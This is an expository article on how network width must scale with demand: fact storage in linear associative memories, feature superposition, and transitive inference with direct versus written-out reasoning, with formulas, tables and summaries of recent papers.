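A fact usually has many possible answers, rather than the two possible values of a label. The simplest model of fact storage is the linear associative memory. If the facts are the capitals of countries, each country and each capital has a fixed random vector of d numbers, where d is the embedding width. A d × d weight matrix turns the country's vector into an output vector, and each capital's score is the dot product of its own vector with that output. The memory has stored the fact if the right capital scores higher than all the others. With p facts there are p possible answers (p no longer stands for a success rate).

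Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a d × d weight matrix can store a number of facts proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors. They also trained matrices of different sizes and recorded the most facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. In these experiments, d² had to grow in proportion to p · log p for the matrix to recall p facts.

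A counting argument explains this combination. Choosing one of p answers takes log₂ p bits, so p facts take about p · log₂ p bits. If each of the d² weights holds a bounded amount of information, d² must grow at least as fast as p · log p. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) frames the argument in terms of probability. A matrix chosen without regard to the facts gets any given fact right with probability 1/p, and if the facts are independent, it gets all of them right with probability (1/p)^p = e^(−p · ln p). Adjusting d² weights can make up for a probability that shrinks exponentially in d², but not for one that shrinks faster. The transition should therefore lie at a fixed value of p · ln p / d².

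The argument leaves that value open. To estimate it, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, compare the right answer with its strongest rival. If the right answer's score is about 1, the wrong answers' scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √p / d. The largest of p such scores lies about √(2 · ln p) standard deviations above zero. The right answer therefore wins if

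1 > √(2 · p · ln p) / d, or d² > 2 · p · ln p

The load p · ln p / d² has a critical value of 1/2. This is about 0.72 bits per weight, compared with 2 for the perceptron at its critical load.

Giorlandino and colleagues derived this value for a simplified problem in which each fact has its own separate set of wrong answers. Barnfield and colleagues then proved it for the original problem, in which all facts share one set of possible answers. In the limit of large d, some matrix stores every fact if the ratio d² / (p · ln p) stays above 2, and no matrix does if the ratio stays below 2.

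### The exponent and its logarithm

The threshold width is therefore √(2 · p · ln p), which grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of facts. The slope of its logarithm against ln p is

γ = 1/2 · (1 + 1/ln p)

or 0.57 at a thousand facts and 0.54 at a million. Measured in parameters, the slope is twice as large, 1.14 and 1.07. The ratio of width to facts is thus a poor predictor, since a matrix twice as wide stores almost four times as many facts. The ratio of parameters to facts comes close to being enough.

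The logarithm comes from the scoring rule, which requires the right answer to beat every rival. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed a weaker rule, under which the right answer only has to beat the average score of the top fraction r of wrong answers. This guarantees it a place within roughly that top fraction. The transition then lies at a fixed number of facts per weight, with no logarithm, so γ is exactly 1/2 in width and 1 in parameters. Gardner's formula, with a margin κ that depends on r, gives a critical load of 0.12 facts per weight for r = 1% and 0.25 for r = 10%. The load approaches 2, the perceptron's value, as r approaches 100%. These thresholds allow a vanishing share of the facts to fail.

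### How far real thresholds are from the limit

Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with Adam, a standard optimiser, at 25 loads between 0.4 and 1.0 and embedding widths from 50 to 500, using five random sets of facts for each setting. Accuracy was perfect at low loads and fell sharply beyond a certain load. At the widths tested, the matrices stored more facts than the asymptotic formula predicts. The transitions in the simplified and original problems were indistinguishable, although memory limits restricted the simplified one to widths of 150 or less.

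In a separate experiment, Giorlandino and colleagues searched for the largest number of facts that a matrix could learn without error, at ten widths from 24 to 512. They plotted the critical loads against 1/ln d and drew a straight line through the four largest widths, which extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01 at infinite width, in agreement with the theory. Convergence is slow because the largest of p random scores approaches its limiting value with corrections of order 1/ln p, up to even more slowly varying factors.

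For thresholds at finite size, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula:

d² = p · (2 · ln p − 3 · ln ln p)

In their simulations at seven widths, the fitted coefficient of the second term was −2.97. The formula implies the following thresholds:

| Facts p | Asymptotic threshold width | Width with the correction | Load p · ln p / d² at threshold | Slope γ with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
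| 1,000 | 118 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 429 | 343 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,260 | 4,440 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 204,000 | 180,000 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

At a billion facts, the critical load is still 28% above its limit of 0.5, so accuracy curves from different widths do not collapse onto a single curve when plotted against p · ln p / d². The corrected widths are approximate because the conjecture leaves out any term that grows more slowly than p · ln ln p. For example, an extra term equal to p would change the width at 1,000 facts by about 6%.

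Such corrections matter for extrapolation. Suppose the conjectured formula is exact and a team measures the threshold at 1,000 and 10,000 facts. The team finds an exponent of 0.58 and predicts that a billion facts need a width of about 283,000, which is 57% too wide and gives the matrix about 2.5 times too many weights. Using the asymptotic exponent of 1/2 from the same starting point gives about 108,000, which is 40% too narrow. A power law fits well over the measured range, but both extrapolations are wrong because the true curve contains a logarithm.

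The threshold also depends on how the matrix is built. Multiplying a d × m matrix by an m × d matrix gives a two-layer linear network whose rank fraction is m/d. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated critical loads of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.31 for rank fractions of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so halving the full rank lowers the capacity by only 8%. They proved that these loads are achievable in the original problem, but for rank fractions below 1, their proof that no higher load is possible covers only the simplified problem.

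As long as m/d stays constant, a lower rank fraction raises the threshold width by a constant factor, about 1.27 at a rank fraction of 1/4, and leaves γ unchanged. But if m stays fixed while d grows, γ is about 1 instead of 1/2. Nichani and colleagues showed that capacity scales with m · d up to logarithmic factors, so with m fixed, the threshold for d grows roughly in proportion to p.

### What training finds

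Above the critical load, no suitable weights exist. Below it, they exist, but training may still fail to find them. For the full-rank associative memory, enough training does find them, because the set of successful matrices is convex, meaning that the average of two successful matrices is also successful. Barnfield and colleagues showed that minimising the usual training loss, with an ever weaker penalty on large weights, finds a matrix that stores all the facts whenever one exists.

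Methods that use less computation need larger matrices. The classical Hebbian rule builds the matrix in one pass by adding up the outer product of each fact's two vectors. It requires d² > 8 · p · ln p, which means twice the width and four times the weights of the best possible matrix. This changes the constant in the threshold but not its exponent. Giorlandino and colleagues trace the difference in size to the scores of the right answers, which fluctuate under the Hebbian rule as widely as those of the wrong answers, so some fall too low. The best matrices raise each right answer's score just above the highest wrong score.

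Stopping training early can change the exponent too. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies facts of unequal frequency, where the i-th most common fact has frequency proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1. It compares plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. With enough data in each step, and up to logarithmic factors, one step of gradient descent stores the d^(1/(2s)) most common facts, while one step of Muon stores the d^(1 + 1/(2s)) most common.

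For s = 1.5, these are d^(1/3) for gradient descent and d^(4/3) for Muon, so the threshold width grows as the number of facts to the power 3 under gradient descent and 0.75 under Muon. In a simplified model of longer training, Kim and colleagues found that both methods approach the limit of about d² facts. At s = 1.5, γ falls to 0.54 after five steps with Muon and after eight with gradient descent. An experimenter who used a small fixed number of steps could therefore measure an exponent anywhere between 0.5 and 3 for the same matrix and the same facts.

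In some storage problems, gradient descent appears to fail at loads where solutions still exist, even after long training. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, studied two variants of the perceptron whose solutions do not form a convex set. One has a negative margin, which allows a pattern to land on the wrong side by a limited amount, and the other is a two-layer network whose hidden units each receive a separate share of the inputs. They calculated a critical load of 2.65 patterns per weight for the two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and up to 100,000 training steps, gradient descent stopped finding solutions at clearly lower loads. It also stopped below the critical load for the negative-margin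 perceptron, even with up to 2 million steps.

The evidence for this gap comes from simulations and a capacity calculated with the replica method, a physics technique that mathematicians have justified only in some cases, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail. The ordinary perceptron, with a zero or positive margin, shows no such gap, because its solutions form a convex set and known algorithms reach the critical load. For some negative margins, incremental approximate message passing provably reaches capacity, but Annesi and colleagues report that gradient descent falls short there too. If gradient descent fails at a fixed load as networks grow, γ is still 1 and only the constant changes, but a fourfold range of sizes is too narrow to establish that the load stays fixed.

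Training also gets harder when a network must find the relevant item before recalling the fact. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed a one-layer transformer that must pick out one marked token from a sequence of random ones and give the answer paired with it. For short sequences, a few steps of gradient descent reach the best possible capacity with little more data than it takes to see every token once. Longer sequences require a wider network or more data for the same number of facts. Vural and colleagues proved that part of this increase is unavoidable for any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained network. They observed a similar dependence on sequence length in experiments that trained the network until its error was low, so the number of facts alone does not determine the threshold width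 for this task.

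## Representing more features than neurons

An associative memory stores facts in its weights, and a layer of w units has roughly w² weights. A network also has to represent what it has computed about the current input, and for this it can use only the outputs of its w units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If every feature needed its own unit, the threshold width would equal the number of features. But a layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' patterns of activity overlap, which is called superposition.

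*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two units. Red, green and blue are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a mixture is the sum of its arrows. Any mixture of at most two of the colours has its own point, but a mixture of all three can share a point with another mixture. For example, a dark red (red at one third strength) lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The code therefore works only if few features are active at once.

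Networks can learn such codes through training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other mainly when they are active together, which is rare if each is seldom active, and a ReLU can filter out weak interference.

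### From partial to full representation

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of network with thousands of features. An input is a list of n feature strengths, of which k on average are above zero. The network compresses the list to w numbers with a matrix, expands them back to n with the matrix's transpose, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the mean squared difference between output and input. In the basic version, all features are equally important and equally often active, and an active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

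With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, narrow networks represent some features with vectors of substantial length and give the rest vectors of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Even these networks represent more features than they have units. As the width grows, the share of represented features rises gradually, reaching 100% at a critical width.

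The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that diagrams of this kind depend on whether training reaches the best solution. Guo and colleagues found no change when they trained for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000, and ten seeds gave nearly identical results at the settings they repeated. They also derived the critical width from the loss by comparing how much dropping a feature adds to it with how much representing the feature adds.

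If the network drops a feature, the output for it stays near zero, and the error is the square of the feature's strength whenever it is active. The mean square of a strength between 0 and 2 is 4/3, and the feature is active with probability k/n, so

loss if dropped ≈ (4/3) · k/n

which does not depend on the width.

If the network represents the feature, other active features disturb it. The squared overlap between two vectors is about 1/w, so k active features produce noise with a variance of about (4/3) · k/w. Most features are inactive at any moment, and their outputs should be zero. The network therefore sets a negative bias, which pushes the noise below zero, where the ReLU removes it. The best bias is about √(2 · ln(n/k)) standard deviations of the noise. This bias also weakens the features that are active. By stretching its vectors slightly, the network can correct for this on average,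 but a quarter of the squared bias remains as error because strengths vary. Multiplying by the probability that the feature is active gives

loss if represented ≈ (2/3) · k² · ln(n/k) / (n · w)

The two costs are equal at w = ½ · k · ln(n/k). Full representation takes twice this width, because each additional feature also adds noise to all the others. If the network represents a fraction f of the features, the noise shrinks by the factor f, and the average loss is f² times the second cost plus (1 − f) times the first. This is smallest at f = w / (k · ln(n/k)), which reaches 1 at the critical width

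w* = k · ln(n/k)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of 265. Guo and colleagues classify networks trained with these settings as fully representing the features at widths of 350 and above, so the estimate is about the right size but may be somewhat low. The formula's constant is less reliable than its form. For other distributions of feature strength, the formula predicts that a larger variance raises the critical width, but in the experiments it had the opposite effect. A fuller numerical version of the theory gets the direction right. When the researchers divided the widths by k · ln(n/k), the critical points for different k lined up. Because they kept n at 10,000, this result supports the predicted growth with k but provides little evidence about the growth with n.

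In this estimate, the loss multiplied by n/k depends only on x = w/w*, so x is a capacity-to-demand variable. This scaled loss equals 4/3 − (2/3) · x below the critical width and 2/(3x) above it. Both expressions have the same value and slope at x = 1, so the loss alone would show only a gentle bend at the transition. Above the critical width, the loss is inversely proportional to width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same relation in four families of open language models, which is consistent with those models representing all their features with some overlap.

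### The link to compressed sensing

The same combination of k and n appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If at most k of a signal's n entries are nonzero, w = O(k · log(n/k)) measurements are enough to recover it exactly, where O means "up to a constant factor". As with the p · log p threshold for storing facts, a counting argument explains much of this, because specifying which k of the n entries are nonzero takes roughly k · log₂(n/k) bits.

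Compressed sensing recovers a signal by searching all those that fit the measurements for the one whose entries have the smallest total size. A network layer has to read its features in one step, which can change the exponent of k in the required width. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the width must grow almost as k² if a linear readout has to recover every feature on every possible input. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not help much. The k² bound does not apply to the result of Guo and colleagues, which concerns the average loss on random inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same contrast for a one-step readout with a ReLU. It can identify up to order w/log n active features when they are chosen at random, but only up to order √w when the code has to work for every combination. The exponent is thus about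 1 for typical inputs and about 2 when recovery must succeed on every input.

### Two measures of difficulty

The task has two natural measures of difficulty, the number of active features and the total number of features, and the exponent of the critical width depends on how an experimenter raises them:

| What grows | Exponent of the critical width | Value at k = 50, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Active features k, with n fixed | 1 − 1/ln(n/k) | 0.81 |
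| Total features n, with k fixed | 1/ln(n/k) | 0.19 |
| Both in proportion | 1 | 1 |

Starting from 50 active features out of 10,000, doubling the number of active features requires about 1.7 times the width, while multiplying the total number of features by 100 requires only about 1.9 times. A single feature count would not capture this difference. When features occur with unequal frequencies, the network represents the rarest ones last, and the critical width rises.

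In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) applied the formula to the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose layers are 1,024 units wide. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero. In one middle layer they counted about 28,700 features, with about 218 active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. They then trained five models of widths 128 to 1,024 to imitate the original. The remaining loss fell steadily from 1.32 to 0.59 as width increased.

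This is weak evidence for a threshold at 1,065. No imitator was wider than that, and almost any theory predicts that wider imitators do better. At width 1,024 the formula predicts almost no loss from dropped features, so Sarkar and Deka attribute nearly all of the remaining 0.59 to causes that do not depend on width. The autoencoder could also find at most 32,768 features, and a larger one might have found more.

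### The width needed for a target success rate

Later layers must compute with features as well as store them. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for the next layer to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each feature has a fixed random vector, and the layer holds the sum of the vectors for the k active features. To test a pair, a unit takes the dot product of this sum with the sum of the pair's two vectors. Without noise, the result is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so a cut-off between 1 and 2 gives the answer. A trial succeeds only if every pair is classified correctly.

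The noise on each feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/w), and its most extreme values decide the trial. Let λ₁ be the largest noise to expect among the k active features, in standard deviations, and λ₀ the largest among the n − k inactive ones. The highest score of a pair with one active feature is about λ₁ + λ₀ standard deviations above 1. The lowest score of a pair with two active features is about 2λ₁ below 2. A cut-off fits between them if

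w > k · (3λ₁ + λ₀)²

The right-hand side is the central width. When n = k⁴, it approaches 50 · k · ln k for large k. Reading single features in the same way takes a width of 18 · k · ln k, so testing pairs raises the constant, but the width still grows as k · ln k.

Only about 15% of trials succeed at the central width, so Li and colleagues also calculated the width needed for a chosen success rate. With 1,024 active features and n = k⁴, a 50% success rate requires 1.10 times the central width, 90% requires 1.29 times, 99% requires 1.54 times and 99.9% requires 1.80 times. The next table gives the widths for 99% success at other values of k, with central widths calculated from the formula.

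| Active features k | Central width | 99% width relative to central width | 99% width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (2⁶) | 8,800 | 2.20 | 19,500 |
| 256 (2⁸) | 51,700 | 1.75 | 90,500 |
| 1,024 (2¹⁰) | 273,000 | 1.54 | 421,000 |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 6.5 million | 1.35 | 8.8 million |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 630 million | 1.22 | 768 million |

The transition sharpens very slowly as k grows. From the first row to the last, k grows by a factor of 16,384, while the extra width needed for 99% success falls from 120% to 22% of the central width, a factor of about 5.5. The perceptron's transition narrows with the square root of its size, so the same growth would make it 128 times narrower. The transition here sharpens more slowly because a few extreme noise values determine the outcome of each trial, and their relative spread shrinks only as 1/ln k.

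Fitting the joint rule between 15% and 99% success would give a width exponent a of about 8 at k = 64, 15 at k = 1,024 and 32 at k = 1,048,576. As with the perceptron, the ratio of width to central width is therefore not enough to predict the success rate. A layer with 2.2 times its central width fails in 1% of trials at k = 64, but almost never at k = 1,048,576.

In simulations with 4,096 trials per setting, the success rate at the central width was 14.3%, 13.9% and 15.5% for k = 64, 256 and 1,024, close to the theoretical prediction. At higher success rates, the theory slightly overestimates the width needed. For example, at k = 1,024, 99.8% of trials succeeded at 1.5 times the central width. These calculations use random vectors, and a trained network might learn a code that needs less width.

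Requiring every pair to be right matters a great deal. At k = 1,024 and the central width, about 85% of trials contain at least one error, but the expected share of wrong answers is only about 7 in 10²². If only the average share of errors has to vanish, the width just has to grow faster than k, by any margin, and the requirement no longer includes the logarithm.

### A logarithm that looks like an exponent

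As with fact storage, a logarithmic factor here can be mistaken for a slightly larger exponent. If a threshold grows as k · ln k, its slope on a log-log plot is 1 + 1/ln k, which falls only from 1.24 at k = 64 to 1.07 at k = 1,000,000.

Suppose a team that doesn't know the theory measures the central width at k = 64, 256 and 1,024. The best-fitting power law has an exponent of 1.24 and passes within about 3% of every point. With 50 runs near each threshold, chance could produce deviations of that size, so the team has no reason to doubt the fit. But at k = 1,048,576, the power law predicts a width of about 1.5 billion, more than twice the true 630 million. If the team instead scales up the last point in proportion to k, it gets 280 million, less than half the true value.

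A curve of the form C · k · ln k fits the same three points less well than the power law but extrapolates better. It misses the points by up to 8%, because the central width approaches this form slowly, but its prediction of about 520 million at k = 1,048,576 is only 17% too low. The power law's adjustable exponent helps it fit the measured range, but it does worse outside that range because the true slope keeps falling. Between neighbouring rows of the table, the slope of the central width is 1.27, 1.20, 1.15 and then 1.10. This steady fall is a sign of a logarithm, but the team's three points give only the first two slopes.

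The choice of success rate also changes the apparent exponent. Over the same three values of k, the width for 99% success has a slope of only 1.11, because the narrowing transition offsets part of the logarithm. Extrapolating that slope gives a width about 19% too large at k = 1,048,576. The logarithm can also push the exponent below 1, as it does for Guo and colleagues' critical width when k grows with n fixed. An exponent slightly above or below 1 is therefore compatible with simple proportionality and a logarithmic factor, and whether it is above or below depends on which quantities the experimenter holds constant.

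## Transitive inference with and without written reasoning

In transitive inference, a network has to combine facts as well as store them. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it should conclude that A leads to C. In *Boule or Baguette?*, William Tong, Ege Çakar and Cengiz Pehlevan compare networks that answer such questions immediately with networks that first write out intermediate symbols. In this task, writing out the steps raises the exponent ratio γ for depth from 1 to 2, so the width a network needs grows faster as the chains get longer. This result contrasts with the usual view of written steps as an advantage. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), for example, describes them as extending a model's computing capacity beyond its layers.

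### The task and the two answer formats

The task has B separate branches (the breadth), each a chain of D symbols (the depth), for a total of B · D symbols. The network receives two symbols and has to decide whether the first leads to the second. In half of the examples, both symbols come from the same branch and the first leads to the second. In the other half, they come from different branches. The positions of the two symbols differ by at most k steps in training and by more than k in testing.

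The wrong pairs always come from different branches, so the network only has to recognise whether two symbols share a branch and doesn't have to learn their order. Generalisation tended to be worse when the researchers added reversed pairs, such as C leading to A, as wrong examples. The exponents below are for the easier version, without reversed pairs.

The networks are one-layer transformers of width H. Each symbol has a fixed random vector of H numbers. An attention step averages the vectors in the input, H hidden ReLU units process the average, and a weighted sum of their outputs gives the score. The four weight matrices have H² entries each. The networks have no positional encodings, which normally mark each symbol's place in a sequence. Every network trains for 100,000 steps on batches of B · D examples, so larger tasks get proportionally more examples and each symbol appears about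 equally often.

The direct network answers from the pair alone. The other network learns to list all the remaining symbols in the second symbol's branch before it answers. If the branch is A, B, C, D and the question is whether A leads to C, it writes A, B, D and then "yes". The right answer is "yes" exactly when the first symbol is in the list. The list gets longer as the depth increases.

### The measured exponents

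The researchers varied width, depth and breadth, and plotted accuracy at the training distances as heatmaps. For direct answers, the greatest depth that a network can handle with high accuracy grows as H. With written steps it grows only as √H. The greatest breadth grows as H² in both formats. Solving for the width gives the exponent ratios:

| Format | γ for depth | γ for breadth | Width for twice the depth | Width for twice the breadth |
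|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1/2 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Written steps | 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 1.4 times |

Doubling the depth requires 4 times as many parameters for direct answers and 16 times as many with written steps. Doubling the breadth requires twice as many in both formats.

These exponents are the slopes of lines drawn over the heatmaps. The lines follow the edge of the high-accuracy region closely, but the study reports no regression or error bars for them. The difference between H and √H is large enough to see by eye. Over a 16-fold range of widths, the depth limit would rise 16-fold if it scaled as H and 4-fold if it scaled as √H. But a true slope of 0.9 instead of 1 would reduce the 16-fold rise only to 12-fold, and a logarithm like the one in the threshold for storing facts would be easy to miss in such a plot. The lines are also not enough to test for a data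 collapse, which would require whole accuracy curves at different depths.

The constants, as well as the exponents, determine which format needs less width at a given depth. Written steps could need less width than direct answers when branches are short, but more as the branches grow.

### The maximum-margin argument

*Boule or Baguette?* explains the exponents for direct answers by working out which weights training is likely to find. Networks that learn to classify often end up with weights that maximize the margin, which is how far the scores clear the decision boundary on the correct side, for weights of a fixed total size. The paper therefore derives the structure of such weights and then examines how wide the network must be for that structure to work.

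They first assume that attention gives every input symbol the same weight, which measurements on trained networks support. Each hidden unit then receives the plain average of the input vectors. Gradient descent changes a unit's weights only by adding multiples of these vectors, so if the weights start close to zero, they end up as a sum

weights of the unit = c₁ · x₁ + c₂ · x₂ + … + c_V · x_V

where x₁ to x_V are the vectors of the V = B · D symbols. A positive coefficient c means that the symbol pushes the unit towards activity, and a negative one means that it pushes the other way.

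Next, they assume that all the coefficients have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. Two symbols then activate a unit only if both have positive coefficients, because a positive and a negative one cancel. Let μ be the share of a branch's symbols with positive coefficients. When B and D are large, a pair from the same branch activates the unit with a probability equal to the average of μ² over the branches. For a pair from different branches, the probability is the square of the average μ. The difference between the two,

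average of μ² − (average of μ)²

is the variance of μ across branches.

A unit whose output counts towards "yes" contributes most to the margin when this variance is as large as possible, which happens when μ is 1 in half of the branches and 0 in the other half. The unit is then active for half of the same-branch pairs and a quarter of the different-branch pairs. A unit that counts towards "no" contributes most when the variance is zero, meaning every branch has the same share of positive coefficients. The researchers proved this structure only for inputs of two symbols, but they found it in trained networks of both kinds. In units that count towards "yes", the coefficients within a branch were mostly all positive or all negative.

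The depth limit arises because the "yes" units must respond with the same sign to all D symbols of a branch. The random vectors overlap slightly, like those of superposed features, so a unit's response to one symbol includes interference from all the others. The standard deviation of this interference is about √(B · D / H) times the intended response. About 2% of responses have the wrong sign when the number of symbols is a quarter of the width, 16% when it equals the width, and 31% when it is four times the width. With a fixed number of branches, the depth can therefore grow only in proportion to H, which gives γ = 1.

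Cover's count for the perceptron gives the same exponent without assuming equal coefficients. It implies that a unit with H inputs can sort the symbols into positive and negative branches only if B · D stays below about 2H.

This argument would also give γ = 1 for breadth, but the measured value is 1/2. To explain the difference, the researchers drop the assumption that all coefficients have the same magnitude. Suppose each of the H units specialises in B/H branches and has coefficients near zero for the rest. Then only D · B/H symbols interfere with one another in each unit. At a fixed depth, the condition becomes that B/H grows no faster than H, so the breadth can grow as H². Similar specialisation does not work for depth, because a unit that covered only a few symbols in each branch would almost never respond to both symbols of a same-branch pair.

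The evidence for this specialisation is weaker than for the sign structure. In each of 20 networks trained on tasks of different breadth, the researchers took the unit with the largest positive output weight and counted its coefficients more than two standard deviations from zero. The count grew linearly with breadth, as expected if units specialise. But it would also grow linearly if the coefficients were normally distributed, because the number of symbols grows linearly with breadth and about 5% of the coefficients would lie that far from zero at any breadth.

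### Why a longer list needs more width

The exponent of 2 for written steps comes from a separate argument about how easily a network can detect a repeated symbol in a long list. If attention weighs all L inputs equally, the hidden units see only their average. When all L symbols are different, each component of the average has a variance of 1/L. When one symbol occurs twice, the variance is

(L + 2) / L²

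which is larger by a factor of 1 + 2/L. The difference is 10% for 20 symbols and 1% for 200. A variance estimated from H components has a relative error of about √(2/H), so a network can detect the repetition only if 2/L is not much smaller than this error. H therefore has to grow as L², and since the list covers a whole branch, L grows in proportion to D.

The study makes this precise with the total variation distance, which measures how well any method can tell two distributions apart. It derives an upper bound on accuracy of 1/2 + constant · √H/L, and the inequalities in the proof give a constant of about 0.35. Reaching 90% accuracy then requires a width of at least 512 for an input of 20 symbols and at least 2,048 for one of 40. In this theory, H/D² is a capacity-to-demand variable, but the theory provides only a ceiling for the accuracy curve.

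The calculation assumes that every example contains freshly drawn random vectors, but in the experiments the vectors stay fixed throughout training. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the approximation may hold when there are many symbols and inputs rarely repeat. But with equal attention, the average for a positive example depends only on which branch the network lists and which symbol comes first. There are only about B · D such averages, and each occurs about 50,000 times during training, so a network could learn these particular averages instead of detecting repetition in general. The √H prediction agrees with the heatmaps, but the reason for the agreement is less certain.

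The analysis also assumes that the network has a complete and correct list when it answers, so it doesn't account for mistakes in writing the list. Attention that gave the repeated symbol more weight might avoid the dilution altogether, in which case γ could be lower. Extra layers are another resource that the one-layer networks lack. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that networks that predict several steps ahead gained more from added layers than from wider embeddings.

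### Breadth and unseen distances

Breadth has the same exponent in both formats at the training distances, but its effect on accuracy at longer distances differs greatly. With branches of 30 symbols, the direct network's accuracy there fell quickly as the number of branches grew, while accuracy stayed high for the network that wrote out its reasoning.

The direct network fails because its "no" units learn a pattern that holds only at short range. Training suppresses their response to two symbols of the same branch within k steps of each other, but not to symbols further apart, so the units can become active for distant pairs that belong together. The researchers trained 100 direct networks on 50 branches of 10 symbols, with training distances of up to 5. At longer distances, the networks wrongly answered "no" to nearly all same-branch pairs.

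More branches make this worse, because each symbol occurs in wrong pairs with more partners, and every such pair pushes the score down. If the total push is proportional to B while the spread of the scores stays the same, a standard inequality limits the chance of a correct "yes" to at most a constant times 1/B². The measured accuracy fell at close to this rate, particularly at the longest distances. The estimate does not depend on the width, so if success meant accuracy at unseen distances, the direct network might have no threshold width and thus no exponent to measure.

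The written list removes the problem because it contains the whole branch and, without positional encodings, the order of all but the last symbol makes no difference. Swapping two symbols therefore turns a long-distance question into a short-distance one from the training set, so a network that answers all the training questions correctly also answers the test questions correctly. Generalisation was substantially worse with a different format, in which the list stopped as soon as the first symbol appeared.

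In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure of direct answers in language models trained on compound tasks. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of problems but collapsed on new combinations, even with very large training sets.

### Proofs in propositional logic

To look for the same pattern in larger models, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan built PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic. Each statement uses "and", "or" and "implies" to combine variables and the constants "true" and "false". The model decides whether the statement holds for every assignment of truth values to its variables. Each statement comes with a proof or a failed proof search in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Depth is the number of distinct proof states visited in reaching the verdict, including dead ends. Breadth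 is the number of different statements with a given number of atoms (variables and constants).

The dataset has four subsets:

- **Full** contains 3.6 million statements with all three connectives and up to 5 atoms. It is broad and fairly shallow.
- **Imply** contains 11 million statements with "implies" as the only connective and up to 7 atoms. It is also broad and fairly shallow.
- **Or** contains 8.7 million statements that amount to checking whether a variable occurs in a list. It is narrow.
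- **Pigeonhole** contains 51,000 variations on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. It is narrow and by far the deepest, because the proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

The researchers fine-tuned models from three open families, Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The largest Qwen model had 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion for Pigeonhole, where training costs more. One version of each model learned to give only the verdict, and the other learned to write the proof first. Training used 80,000 examples with proofs no longer than the subset's median, and testing used longer ones. For the largest Qwen models, the average accuracies were:

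| Subset | Direct verdict | Written proof first | Written outputs without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Imply | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Or | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

In all three model families, written proofs helped on the broad subsets but hurt on the narrow ones. On Pigeonhole, models that answered directly outperformed those that wrote proofs by up to 50 percentage points.

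The large gap on Imply arises partly because 99% of its training statements were true, but only 14% of its test statements were. The direct model recognised only 27% of the false test statements. Giving true and false statements equal weight and allowing for missing verdicts reduced the gap from 42 points to between 7 and 11. The direction of the difference stayed the same in all four subsets.

On Pigeonhole, about half of the written outputs hit the 32,000-token limit without a verdict and counted as errors. About 72% of the outputs that ended in a verdict were right, so unfinished outputs account for much of the gap. In one example, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a proof state 100 instead of 59 and never finished.

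This mechanism differs from the one in the theory of transitive inference, which assumes a finished and correct list. The researchers warn that the theory does not fully explain the large models, and that the four subsets differ in syntax, vocabulary and proof length as well as in depth and breadth. The depth exponents concern accuracy at the training distances, whereas both kinds of language model did well on new statements with proofs of familiar length and differed mainly on longer ones. The logic experiment therefore provides no estimate of γ.

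The format of the answer affects accuracy, apart from the extra information the proofs provide. In a follow-up, the researchers took models that had already learned to write proofs and trained them further, on about the same amount of text, either to give only the verdict or to continue writing proofs. Written proofs still did better on Full, with a median accuracy of 82% against 69% for direct verdicts, and worse on Pigeonhole, with 2% against 48%. The Pigeonhole figures come from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and only four or five runs, which varied widely.

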